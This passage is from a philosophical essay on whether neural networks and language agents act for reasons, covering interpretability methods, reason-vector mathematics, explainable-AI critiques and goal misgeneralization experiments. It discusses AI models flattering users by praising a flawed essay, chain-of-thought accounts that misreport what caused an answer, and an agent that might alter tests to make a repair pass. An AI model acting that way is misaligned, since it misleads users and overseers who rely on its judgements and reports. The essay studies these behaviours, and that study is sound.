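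When researchers fine-tuned that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. The generality condition requires a belief to have wider effects of this kind, which the rat with the poisoned food could not show. But the change did not spread as far as a change of belief should, because the altered model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Causal tracing also handles only one fact at a time, which researchers have to choose in advance.

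Probes can read propositions as well as single features, as they did with the board in the Othello model. When researchers changed the activations so that a probe read "white" instead of "black" for square e4, the model chose moves that suited a white piece there. This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone because it shows that the model used the information. Millière and Buckner add that later research found that this model tracks the board with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than a single consistent procedure.

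It is hard to train a probe for each proposition a language model might represent. Researchers have made some progress by using separate probes to find names and countries, and another to find which name goes with which country, so they can read off, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. All such probes need examples for which researchers already know the right answer, and these are easy to get for a board game but much harder to get for a conversation.

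A probe may also learn the wrong thing. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes may have learned to detect something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence like those on Wikipedia.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing in advance what to look for. It is a small network that re-encodes another network's activations using a much longer list of units, only a few of which may be active at once, and then reconstructs the original activations. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied one with 34 million units to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 units were active at a time, and just under half of all the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded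 to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge constantly.

Many units seem to correspond to concepts, but every proposition cannot have its own unit, so a list of active units is not yet a list of thoughts. Another unit, directly relevant to the essay case, is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept. The unit may therefore indicate only a disposition. The model could have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the results do not show that it does.

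The fourth method is to read a model's chain of thought, the working that some models write before they answer. This text is already in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities, so at best it would itself be a thought log. But its account of what produced the answer is often inaccurate, and it leaves out a great deal.

Chalmers finds that the first three methods have made some progress with beliefs but very little with goals. One reason is that researchers can usually check a belief against the facts. For example, they know where the pieces are on an Othello board, so they can train a probe to find the states that match. A goal often concerns something that has not happened yet, so there may be no fact to match, and researchers would need an independent way of knowing the model's goals before they could train a probe to find them. This is a serious gap in the search for reasons for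 action, because every account of the flawed essay except the simple trigger needs an end or standard as well as a belief to explain the praise, even if the end is only to give an honest opinion.

### Translating activations into sentences

Researchers have since come closer to writing a log in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) learned from about a million examples, and researchers could then use them on fine-tuned versions of the same model without retraining the oracles. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that, in a study of released oracles, about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

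In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that produce accurate reconstructions, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. The reconstructions capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

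In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and made similar changes to related words. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the difference. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", although the method succeeded only about half the time.

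Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was planning its rhyme. If so, the method has found something like an intention, which the older methods rarely do. However, much of the description reads like a forecast of how the poem would continue. The experiment shows that the state influenced the rhyme, but a forecast could also influence it, since a language model produces text by predicting it. It therefore remains uncertain whether the state is an intention or a forecast, even though its content is fairly clear.

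The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Researchers can check that kind of claim against the text, but they can test claims about what the model believes only indirectly, for example by changing the input and seeing whether the description changes as expected.

### Objections to looking for attitudes

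Some people doubt that there is anything for a thought log to record, perhaps because they think that beliefs require consciousness, understanding or a mind, and that AI systems have none of these. Chalmers replies that researchers can define broader states, which he calls generalised propositional attitudes, that do not require a mind. Even a thermostat arguably represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Such states can help to predict and explain what an AI system does. He treats whether AI systems have genuine beliefs and desires as a separate project.

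This is a good defence of thought logging, but it gives weaker support to the claim that networks act for reasons. If thermostats have generalised attitudes, then having such attitudes cannot be enough to act for a reason. A log would also have to show that considerations bear on one another and that the system can weigh them.

Another objection is that we don't need attitudes, because a network's algorithm and its inputs could in principle explain everything it does. Chalmers accepts that such an explanation will often predict better, but he argues that people may be unable to understand it, that it may not show why the system acted, and that it may leave out general patterns. The first point concerns human limits and does not show that a network has reasons. The second will not persuade anyone who thinks the algorithm fully explains why the system acted. The third is more convincing. Someone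 who followed only the electrons in two chess computers could miss that both were defending their queens, just as Dennett's Martian misses what the different routes to the dinner party have in common.

A system's attitudes may also depend on more than what is inside it. Many philosophers think that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on her surroundings. On a planet where a different substance looked and behaved like water, a person exactly like her inside would be thinking about that substance. Chalmers suggests including facts about the surroundings, or describing the content without relying on them, as in "the clear liquid around here". This would usually be enough to explain behaviour.

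*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which goes back to Davidson and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence about a system equally well. If so, there is no single correct log, and what researchers record will depend partly on how they choose to interpret the system.

A chess computer that wants to win and believes a move will win plays the same move as one that wants to lose and believes the move will lose. Looking inside the network can help tell them apart. If the relevant state is active mainly in winning positions, the information principle favours the first interpretation. Other interpretations may remain, but the same problem arises for people. It gives us reason to doubt that any log is uniquely correct, but no special reason to doubt that networks have attitudes.

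### Neurons as reasons for belief

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) offers a mathematical method as a first step in the programme Chalmers describes. The method treats neurons as reasons for believing propositions, much as dark clouds or a weather forecast can be reasons to believe that it will rain. Such reasons differ in strength, can support several propositions at once, and can add up or work against each other, somewhat like physical forces.

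To apply the method, researchers first choose a set of situations the network might be in, which Hornischer and Leitgeb call possible worlds. They run the network in each one and record how active a particular neuron is. This list is the neuron's reasons vector, *x*. They identify a proposition with the set of situations in which it is true.

Next, they work out how much someone should change their beliefs in response to the neuron. Let *b*(*w*ₖ) be the probability of situation *w*ₖ beforehand, and let *x*ₖ be the neuron's activation in that situation. The updated probability of a proposition *A* is

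(*b* ∗ *x*)(*A*) = Σ over *w*ₖ in *A* of e^(*x*ₖ) · *b*(*w*ₖ), divided by the same sum over all situations.

Situations in which the neuron is more active therefore become more probable. The strength with which the neuron supports *A* depends on how much the odds of *A* have changed, where the odds are the probability that *A* is true divided by the probability that it is false:

*D* = ½ · log(odds of *A* after the update ÷ odds of *A* before it)

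The logarithm is the natural one. Hornischer and Leitgeb say that the neuron speaks for the proposition if *D* is positive and against it if *D* is negative.

Suppose a network reads essays that are either long or short and either well or badly argued. The four possible situations are equally likely, and one neuron has the reasons vector (2, 1, 0, −1).

| Situation | Essay | Activation | e^activation | Probability before | Probability after |
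|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ | long, well argued | 2 | 7.39 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| *w*₂ | short, well argued | 1 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| *w*₃ | long, badly argued | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| *w*₄ | short, badly argued | −1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The proposition that the essay is well argued is the set {*w*₁, *w*₂}. The update raises its odds from 1 to (7.39 + 2.72) ÷ (1.00 + 0.37), or about 7.39. Half the logarithm of 7.39 is 1, so the neuron supports this proposition with strength 1. The proposition that the essay is long is {*w*₁, *w*₃}. Its odds rise from 1 to (7.39 + 1.00) ÷ (2.72 + 0.37), or about 2.72, which gives a strength of 0.5. The neuron thus supports both propositions to different degrees, and we don't have to choose one as the proposition it stands for.

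To interpret a group of neurons, researchers add their vectors. Suppose a second neuron has the vector (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). It counts against the essay being long with strength 0.5 and has no bearing on whether the essay is well argued. The two vectors sum to (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5), which supports "well argued" with strength 1 and has no bearing on length. A group of neurons can therefore stand for a single concept even if some of the neurons in it do not.

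The result depends on which situations the researchers choose. If they had included only long, well-argued essays and short, badly argued ones, the first neuron would have supported "long" and "well argued" equally, with strength 1.5. Someone using the method to find out whether a model responds to quality or length would need to include essays that are long but badly argued, or short but well argued.

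### Testing the method

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy. They used 1,024 images, with their correct labels, as the situations. Neurons in later layers generally gave stronger reasons for or against particular digits than neurons in earlier layers. In the final layer, each digit's output neuron gave a strong reason for that digit, and the other output neurons gave strong reasons against it.

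These strengths come from how a neuron's activity varies with the input, so on their own they meet only the information principle. To test whether the network uses the neurons as the strengths suggest, the researchers intervened on a layer of 128 neurons near the output. They showed the network an image of a digit, took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit, and replaced each activation *a* with *m* − 3*a*, where *m* is the neuron's average activation. For every digit except 1, this changed the correct prediction in all cases.

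Getting the network to predict a particular wrong digit is harder. The researchers showed it images of other digits and changed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly towards the chosen digit, this time to *m* − 5*a*. This worked about 60 per cent of the time for most digits, but not for 3, 4 and 9. It is better evidence than the first test, because large changes to any 20 of the 128 neurons might disrupt the prediction. Comparing these results with changes to 20 random neurons would help to show how much the strengths contribute.

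The researchers also trained a new network to give its output neurons stronger reasons for the correct digits. Its accuracy hardly changed, but steering it towards a chosen digit now worked 60 to 80 per cent of the time for every digit. It was also harder to fool with noise designed to cause mistakes. At one noise level it classified 78.6 per cent of images correctly, compared with 69.9 per cent for an otherwise similar network. A different way of training for reasons raised the success rate of steering to well above 90 per cent for every digit except 2, but did not make the network harder to fool. Evidently, making a network's internal states easier to interpret and steer does not always make its judgements more reliable.

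Finally, they applied the method to a language model with about half a billion weights, which classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. They changed the activations of the five neurons in the last layer that counted most strongly towards a positive classification and the five that counted most strongly against it. This reversed 97.9 per cent of the model's correct "positive" classifications, and a similar change reversed 98.6 per cent of its correct "negative" ones. Because these neurons are so close to the output, we can learn little from this result about how the model reached its classifications. But similar changes also made its free-form answers about the film *Titanic* more positive or more negative, so the effect was not limited to the choice between two labels.

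### From reasons for belief to reasons for action

Hornischer and Leitgeb restrict their method to reasons for belief. They also use "reason" in a thin sense, because the formula assigns a strength to any neuron whose activity varies across situations, even in an untrained network. One could give a thermostat's sensor a reasons vector and calculate how strongly it supports the claim that the room is warm. Only the interventions provide evidence that the network itself relies on a neuron in that way.

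For the flawed essay, the method could help test whether the model took the essay to be good. Researchers could look for neurons that support the proposition "this essay is well argued", check whether they are active for this essay, and see whether changing them reduces the praise. They could also look for neurons that support "praise will please this user". But a model could register that praise will please the user and still praise the essay for some other reason, or for none. The formula measures how strongly a neuron supports the truth of a proposition. Whether that proposition counts for or against praising the essay, or neither, depends on the model's goals.

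## The view that a network has causes but no reasons

Perhaps the model has no goals, so nothing counts for or against praising the essay from its point of view. On this view, the weights, the essay and the user's request caused the praise, and once we know how, there is no further question about which consideration the model acted on. People who hold this view deny that the model had a motivating reason for its reply, but not that there were normative reasons to criticise the essay.

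Having a normative reason may require very little. Watkins (2024), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound its alarm when smoke reaches it, and for a Venus flytrap to close around its prey, although neither is an agent. Even if Watkins is right, it does not follow that the detector sounds its alarm *for* that reason.

### Graff's two arguments

Graff denies that the systems studied in explainable AI have reasons for their outputs. This field develops methods for explaining the outputs of systems too complex to understand by inspection. Zerilli defends explaining a system's outputs by its reasons, as do Baum and colleagues. In response, Graff divides theories of motivating reasons into two main families and argues that neither applies to these systems.

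Theories in the causal or dispositional family explain motivating reasons by an agent's internal causes or its tendencies to behave. Davidson's claim that the reason a person acts on must also cause the action is an example. For these theories, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that acts for a reason takes some consideration to count in favour of the action. This is a normative attitude.
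2. On a causal or dispositional theory, the agent's causal or dispositional states must give rise to that attitude.
3. It is unclear how such states in a black-box model could do so.
4. We therefore have no basis for saying that the model acted for a reason.

Suppose a bank's network gives low scores to applicants with large debts. Researchers might trace how the debt figure raises certain activations and how those activations lower the score. This would explain the score, but causing a lower score is not the same as being a reason against the loan. Similarly, a bathroom scale shows a higher number for a heavier person, but nobody thinks the scale treats the extra weight as a reason to show that number.

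The argument puts the burden of proof on those who attribute reasons to a network. They could meet it by describing a causal or dispositional structure that would be enough for having reasons. They might add that we also don't know how nerve cells produce Ada's view that a lecture is worth attending, yet nobody concludes that she had no reason to go. But we already know that Ada has such attitudes and lack only an account of the mechanism, whereas it is still disputed whether a network has them.

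Interpretive theories hold that giving someone's reason is a way of making sense of what they did. For these theories, Graff's argument has different premises:

1. A reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective.
2. Whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to answer further normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and answer them accurately.
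3. The explanation also assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs.
4. Black-box models, and the methods for explaining them, do not meet these conditions.
5. Those methods therefore do not provide reason explanations.

If someone asks why the lecture mattered to Ada, her friends might answer that it covers a topic in her exam, and that she needs to pass the exam to become an engineer. Each answer gives something that made going seem worthwhile to her. If the bank's explanation method reports that debt had the largest effect on a score, an applicant may ask why debt matters. The answer might be that people with large debts often fail to repay and the bank loses money. But that is the bank's concern, and nothing in the report shows that the network shares it.

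In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff goes further about moral reasons. He suggests that AI systems have none, now or in the foreseeable future, because they do not share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared practices within which people's words and actions make sense. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from one another and hold one another responsible, and AI systems are not fully part of it.

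The thesis also bears on McDowell's kind person, who sees what a situation requires without applying rules. Graff argues that AI systems lack this skill, so we cannot trust them to respond to what matters morally across a wide range of situations. He thinks they may manage it in limited domains, and he sketches a system that learns from data how much weight to give each moral rule, using the same kind of training procedure as a neural network. He therefore does not think learning by adjusting numbers prevents a system from weighing considerations usefully. Researchers can test how widely a given network can do this, but no test of its outputs could show that it shares our form of life.

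### What explanation methods find

A narrower argument that networks have no reasons starts from how explanations of their decisions are made. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, imagine a law school that uses a network to choose students by their grade average and their score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. LIME, the method used in the wolf and snow example, replaces the curve with a straight line that fits well near a particular applicant.

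For applicants with average scores, the line and the curve give nearly the same results. But if the school uses that line to advise a student with an LSAT score of 175, she will think a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires at least 3.4. LIME can draw a new line for her, but her explanation may then contradict the one another applicant received. Babic and Cohen compare this to a man whose date turns him down, saying she never dates men under six feet tall. A month later he learns she is seeing someone who is five foot eight.

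In another of their examples, a prisoner asks a judge's clerk why the judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner had not, so the clerk gives this as the reason. That explanation fits the data, but good behaviour or volunteering might fit it too, and the clerk doesn't know which of them influenced the judge.

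SHAP, another widely used method, divides responsibility for an output among the facts in the input. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, explain the idea with a shared taxi. If Alice books, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books, it costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Alice's share is the average of what she adds to the fare in the two cases, (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = $7.50, and Bob's is (10 + 15) ÷ 2 = $12.50. SHAP treats the facts about an applicant as the passengers and the network's output as the fare. It might attribute most of a low loan score to debt, but that share measures debt's effect on the score and would be the same whether or not the network had any aim that debt could frustrate.

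Babic and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are presented as giving motivating reasons but cannot give them. This criticism of the two methods is convincing, but it does not show that there are no motivating reasons to find. The judge in the parole example did have a reason, which is why the clerk's explanation can be false. Babic and colleagues also write that machines generally have no readily discernible motivations and are "only useful or not useful". That is a claim about the machines themselves, and the failure of two methods that do not examine a network's internals cannot establish it.

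### Asking whether an output can be justified

They propose that we stop asking for a system's motivating reasons and ask instead whether there are good normative reasons for what it did. An appeals court already works this way, examining the reasons the trial judge gave without trying to find out what really moved her. Patients likewise take paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and the institutions behind it.

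Understanding a system can even reduce trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car.

In Babic and colleagues' main example, a system places a patient, Tom, at number 57 in a queue of 100 people waiting for a kidney. The first 50 are white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the other 50, including Tom, are Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Knowing how the network computed Tom's place would not settle whether it was fair. People would also have to consider who needs a kidney most, who would benefit longest, whether race may ever play a part, and whether a fair procedure is enough. Someone might defend the same queue if a random draw had produced it, though Babic and colleagues think a random draw is normally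 the wrong way to allocate organs.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want. Asking for a justification instead avoids this difficulty. In the case of the flawed essay, the praise was clearly unjustified because, whatever caused it, the model should have pointed out that the figures contradict the claim.

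But justifying an output does little to help us predict what the system will do next. Suppose two models praise an excellent essay, one because it detects the quality of the argument and the other because praise pleases users. The praise is justified in both cases, and the difference shows only when the models are given a bad essay. Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals court. One reason it matters is that a judge who takes bribes will decide other cases badly too. A full justification of a system would have to cover cases that nobody has seen yet, and for those it helps to know what the system responds to.

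### Frankish's chat game

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) gives language models the benefit of the doubt by judging them from Dennett's intentional stance. He still concludes that they have only one basic motive.

Frankish asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, questions about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and that he was not in Rome on his wedding day. When Frankish asked where Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, it named Berdychiv again. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married there. By the same standard, the model has millions of other beliefs. They are not perfectly stable, since in another trial it replied that the wedding was in Paris.

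Beliefs do not lead to action without desires. When people say something, they usually want to inform, warn, comfort or persuade someone. Dennett's method attributes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish finds no need that a language model would meet by informing or comforting anyone. He compares it with a chess computer. The simplest desire that predicts the computer's moves is the desire to play chess, and it does not play for enjoyment or to pass the time. Similarly, he argues, a language model wants only to play the "chat game", in which a player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively. The rules come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that contributions to a conversation should be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules for one session, such as by asking for fiction or verse.

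On this account, a language model does have a reason for each reply, which is that the reply is a good move in the game. It may have subordinate desires to produce particular text, but it never advises or warns anyone, even when the same words from a person would be advice or a warning.

The flawed essay is a difficult case for the account. Grice's rules include truthfulness, so a model that wanted to follow them and could tell that the figures contradict the claim should say so. If it praises the essay anyway, and regularly praises other weak work, then attributing to it a desire to play the chat game predicts the wrong reply. Frankish allows that models sometimes break the rules, because they learned from records of human conversation rather than from the rules themselves. One could add a rule that good players flatter the user, but then saying that the model wants to play the game would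 hardly differ from saying that it aims to please.

Frankish accepts that the chat game might explain people's words just as well if words were all we had to go on. We attribute richer desires to people because what they say fits with much else that they do. For example, someone who says she is worried about rain also brings in the washing.

### From classifiers to agents

Much of the case for denying that networks have reasons fits those that take in an image or a loan application and output a label or a score. People often explain these networks with saliency methods, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output. These networks cannot answer questions about their decisions, and the only concern one could attribute to them is the trivial one of assigning a score, so they do not meet Graff's conditions for an interpretive explanation.

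A language agent is different because its behaviour can show a recognisable concern, a consideration that outweighs another, and an answer to a why-question. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that sends out incorrect invoices. The agent finds two possible repairs, rejects the shorter one because it would break the refund page, and makes the other. When someone asks why, it mentions the refund page. When it learns that the company is about to remove that page, it switches to the shorter repair.

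It does not matter that the company supplied the concern, just as it would not matter with an employee. It is less certain that the agent's answer meets Graff's requirement that why-questions have *accurate* answers. A language model produces its account of an earlier action the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the account matches what caused the action. Agents clearly improve on classifiers because they can answer, but the accuracy of their answers has to be tested separately.

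Agents also weaken Frankish's argument. He holds that language models only imitate explicit reasoning, because they shuffle sentences without putting the results to any further use. The invoice agent uses its results to edit files, and the invoices come out right. Imitation may explain why its working reads like a programmer's, but the correct repair depends on a particular program that may never have appeared in its training. Even if the agent only wants to play a "repair game", we would have to include keeping the refund page working among the game's aims to predict what the agent does. Its lack of needs doesn't rule out such aims, because Frankish attributes a desire to a chess computer, which has no needs either.

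The premise that best withstands objections is that a network's causal states may not give rise to a normative attitude. Someone who denies that networks have reasons can describe everything the invoice agent does as patterns of activations causing other patterns, and ask which part of this amounts to the agent taking something to *favour* a repair. More varied behaviour makes this question more pressing but doesn't answer it.

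*Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025) suggests that current AI systems also plausibly lack two-way powers, which people have and can either exercise or refrain from exercising. A fragile glass has no such power, since it breaks whenever something strikes it. A language model can give different replies to the same request if its developers let it choose words partly at random, but a random choice is not the same as refraining. How much this matters depends on whether acting for a reason requires a two-way power or only a suitable sensitivity to considerations.

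An agent's outputs need not all have the same kind of explanation. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) argues that the methods social scientists use to understand unfamiliar cultures can help us tell when a language model's behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms. An agent might choose a repair for a reason but repeat a phrase because of a quirk in its training.

### Replies from the rival views

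People who think that reasons are patterns in behaviour can challenge the demand for something beyond the agent's dispositions. On their view, taking the refund page to count against a repair consists in being disposed, among other things, to avoid the repair because of the page, to accept the repair when something more important is at stake, and to look for other ways of protecting the page. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a condition of this kind that researchers could test: a system is committed to a norm if and only if it has a certain capacity to adapt so that it keeps performing as well as its resources allow. If he is right, a normative attitude need not be mysterious. However, he is asking when a system can be held responsible, which probably requires more than acting for reasons.

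Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that understanding a claim is largely a matter of knowing what follows from it and what would support it. Marchettoni argues that an AI system can be a rational agent if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, however complex its network. This game is more demanding than Frankish's, because players must defend their claims when challenged and accept what follows from them. An agent plays it badly if it mentions the refund page and then makes a repair that breaks that page.

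People who think reasons are internal states can explain the repair by, for example, a state that works like a goal of keeping the refund page running. Such a state would be one of Chalmers's generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. Graff could accept that the network has this state and still ask what makes its effects a case of favouring.

A better answer would combine the two approaches. Researchers would look for an internal state that makes the refund page matter to many different decisions, and check that the state's influence rises and falls with the page's importance to the task. If they found one, a denier could still call this only a very good imitation of taking something as a reason, but would find it hard to say what the network lacked that Ada has, other than consciousness or membership of a human community. An interpreter who relies on neither does not have to accept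 that they are required.

### The risks of talking about reasons, and of refusing to

Graff warns that describing a system's outputs in terms of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely too much on the system. Someone who hears that a system rejected an applicant "because she lacked experience" may expect it to treat other inexperienced applicants alike, to change its verdict if she turns out to have experience, and to know why experience matters for the job. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* stresses that people who give a reason, unlike AI systems, can also be expected to act on it later. If the system meets none of these expectations, the user will trust it in cases where it fails. Frankish similarly worries that chatbots' skill may lead users to believe the chatbots want to help and to accept their replies uncritically.

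Some evidence suggests that explanations can have this effect. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites research in which explanations raised people's confidence in AI outputs without making their judgements more accurate, and reports that the benefit depends largely on whether an explanation helps people check the output. But this evidence concerns explanations in general, so a purely causal explanation might also mislead. Giving a reason can even make people more careful. For example, a student who learns that the model praised her essay to please her should rely on the praise less.

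Refusing to speak of reasons has a disadvantage too, since it can make a network's behavior harder to predict. Frankish, who attributes only one basic desire to language models, still thinks that treating them as having beliefs is the only practical way to predict their replies. He suggests imagining a model trained on a language one does not understand. One could predict that its replies would be appropriate, but not what any of them would be. When an agent can act, attributing desires to it matters as much as attributing beliefs. Someone who thinks of the invoice agent as trying to make the program pass its tests will consider that it might change the tests if it cannot find a repair. Someone who has only a list of the inputs that affected its last output may not think to check for this.

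Developers can keep such predictions and limit false expectations by saying what they have tested. They might report that a model's praise drops sharply when users ask for blunt criticism but hardly changes when the essays get worse. "It aims to please" is then a useful summary of those results. A student who reads the results knows to ask for blunt criticism before she submits her essay.

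## Can behaviour alone show which reason a system acts on?

Test results of this kind narrow down the explanations for a model's praise, but more than one remains. A model that praises less when users ask for blunt criticism may aim to please. Or it may just have one habit of praising essays and another of criticising whenever a message contains the word "blunt". A further test could rule out the explanation based on these two habits, but someone could then propose a third habit to account for the new result.

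### One choice, many explanations

Systems with different desires can behave the same way if their beliefs also differ, as with the chess computer that wants to lose and believes that its moves will lose. Likewise, a model that praises the flawed essay might want to annoy the user and believe that praise annoys people. Even if we knew what the model believed, we would still not know how well it acts on what it wants.

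Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this second problem precise. Their argument was about machines that infer what people want from what they do, but it applies to anything that acts. They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent values it. A planner, *p*, turns the reward function into a policy, π, which states what the agent does in every situation. Observers see only the policy, and a planner and reward function together fit it if *p*(*R*) = π.

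For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Watching the agent for longer does not help identify its reward function, because the argument already assumes that observers know what the agent would do in every situation.

Suppose a model always chooses A, praising an essay, over B, criticising it. At least three explanations fit.

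| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | How it chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | takes the action with the highest value | A |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lowest value | A |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | ignores values and always takes A | A |

The maximiser praises because it values praising. The minimiser values criticism more, but it praises because it always acts against its values. The system acting from habit has no values, like the model that has only learned that praise follows essays.

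### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then show that all three explanations in the table are always among the simplest:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the behaviour.
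2. Run the planner on the reward function to get the policy. This adds very little to the program.
3. Build any of the three explanations from the policy. For the maximiser, for example, give a value of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and add the instruction to take the highest value. This also adds very little.

Each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. The result holds for any reasonable programming language, though it can fail in a contrived one. If we reverse the sign of every value and have the planner aim for the lowest value instead of the highest, the length of the program hardly changes, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

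Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation of a person will be more complex than these three, because it has to separate what she wants from her mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to specify the size of every such bias.

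This part of the argument is not a proof. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might itself work out what she wants and how she tries to get it, and then the realistic explanation would be about as simple as the others. The argument may also prove too much. A bare list of everything that ever happens fits the evidence as well as the laws of physics do, and physicists do not give up on laws for that reason. These objections are fair, but at best they put the realistic explanation level with its rivals, because the version with every sign reversed is still just as simple.

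### Assumptions that narrow the options

Strictly speaking, behaviour alone cannot show which reason a system acts on. Observers also need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One is Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter who assumes that a system is mostly rational can dismiss the minimiser immediately.

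*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises a difficulty for Chalmers's thought log that may remain even if we assume that a system is ideally rational. The paper leaves us a choice between giving up the idea that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation attributes to it and defending constraints strict enough to leave a single interpretation.

The second option is stricter than most purposes require. We can tell whether Ada went to college for the lecture or to meet a friend without narrowing her beliefs and desires down to a single possible set. Constraints are useful if they distinguish between reasons that would lead to different behaviour in cases people care about.

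Charity does not help against the habit, however, because it assumes that there is an agent to interpret. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two possibilities directly. They calculate how probable the observed behaviour, τ, would be if it came from an agent with some goal *R*, and how probable it would be if it came from a "device" *d*, a fixed policy with no goal behind it:

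*P*(τ if agent) = Σ over goals *R* of *P*(τ given *R*) · *P*(*R*)

*P*(τ if device) = Σ over devices *d* of *P*(τ given *d*) · *P*(*d*)

One test of this method used a small grid in which an agent's goal was to reach a particular square. One policy kept going to the square where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and the method gave it a probability of only 0.07. Roughly, a single goal explains the path from every starting point, while describing the system as a device requires a separate instruction for each square.

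The answer depends on the probabilities the researchers assign to goals and devices beforehand. If they thought it likely that a device would exactly imitate an agent, they would learn nothing from the comparison. So these probabilities are also normative assumptions, though modest ones. The researchers add that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

### Moving the coin

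Given such assumptions, a well-chosen test can reveal a lot. In their best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably, but their success was consistent with at least three goals: getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right.

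The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, so it had not learned to pursue the coin. To tell the other two goals apart, they made the end wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but in all 114 cases the agent ran straight through.

The system also had a second part, the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, while the part that chose the moves favoured going right. It is unclear whether we should call going right or reaching the wall the goal of the whole system.

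Agents did much better when the coin's position varied in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

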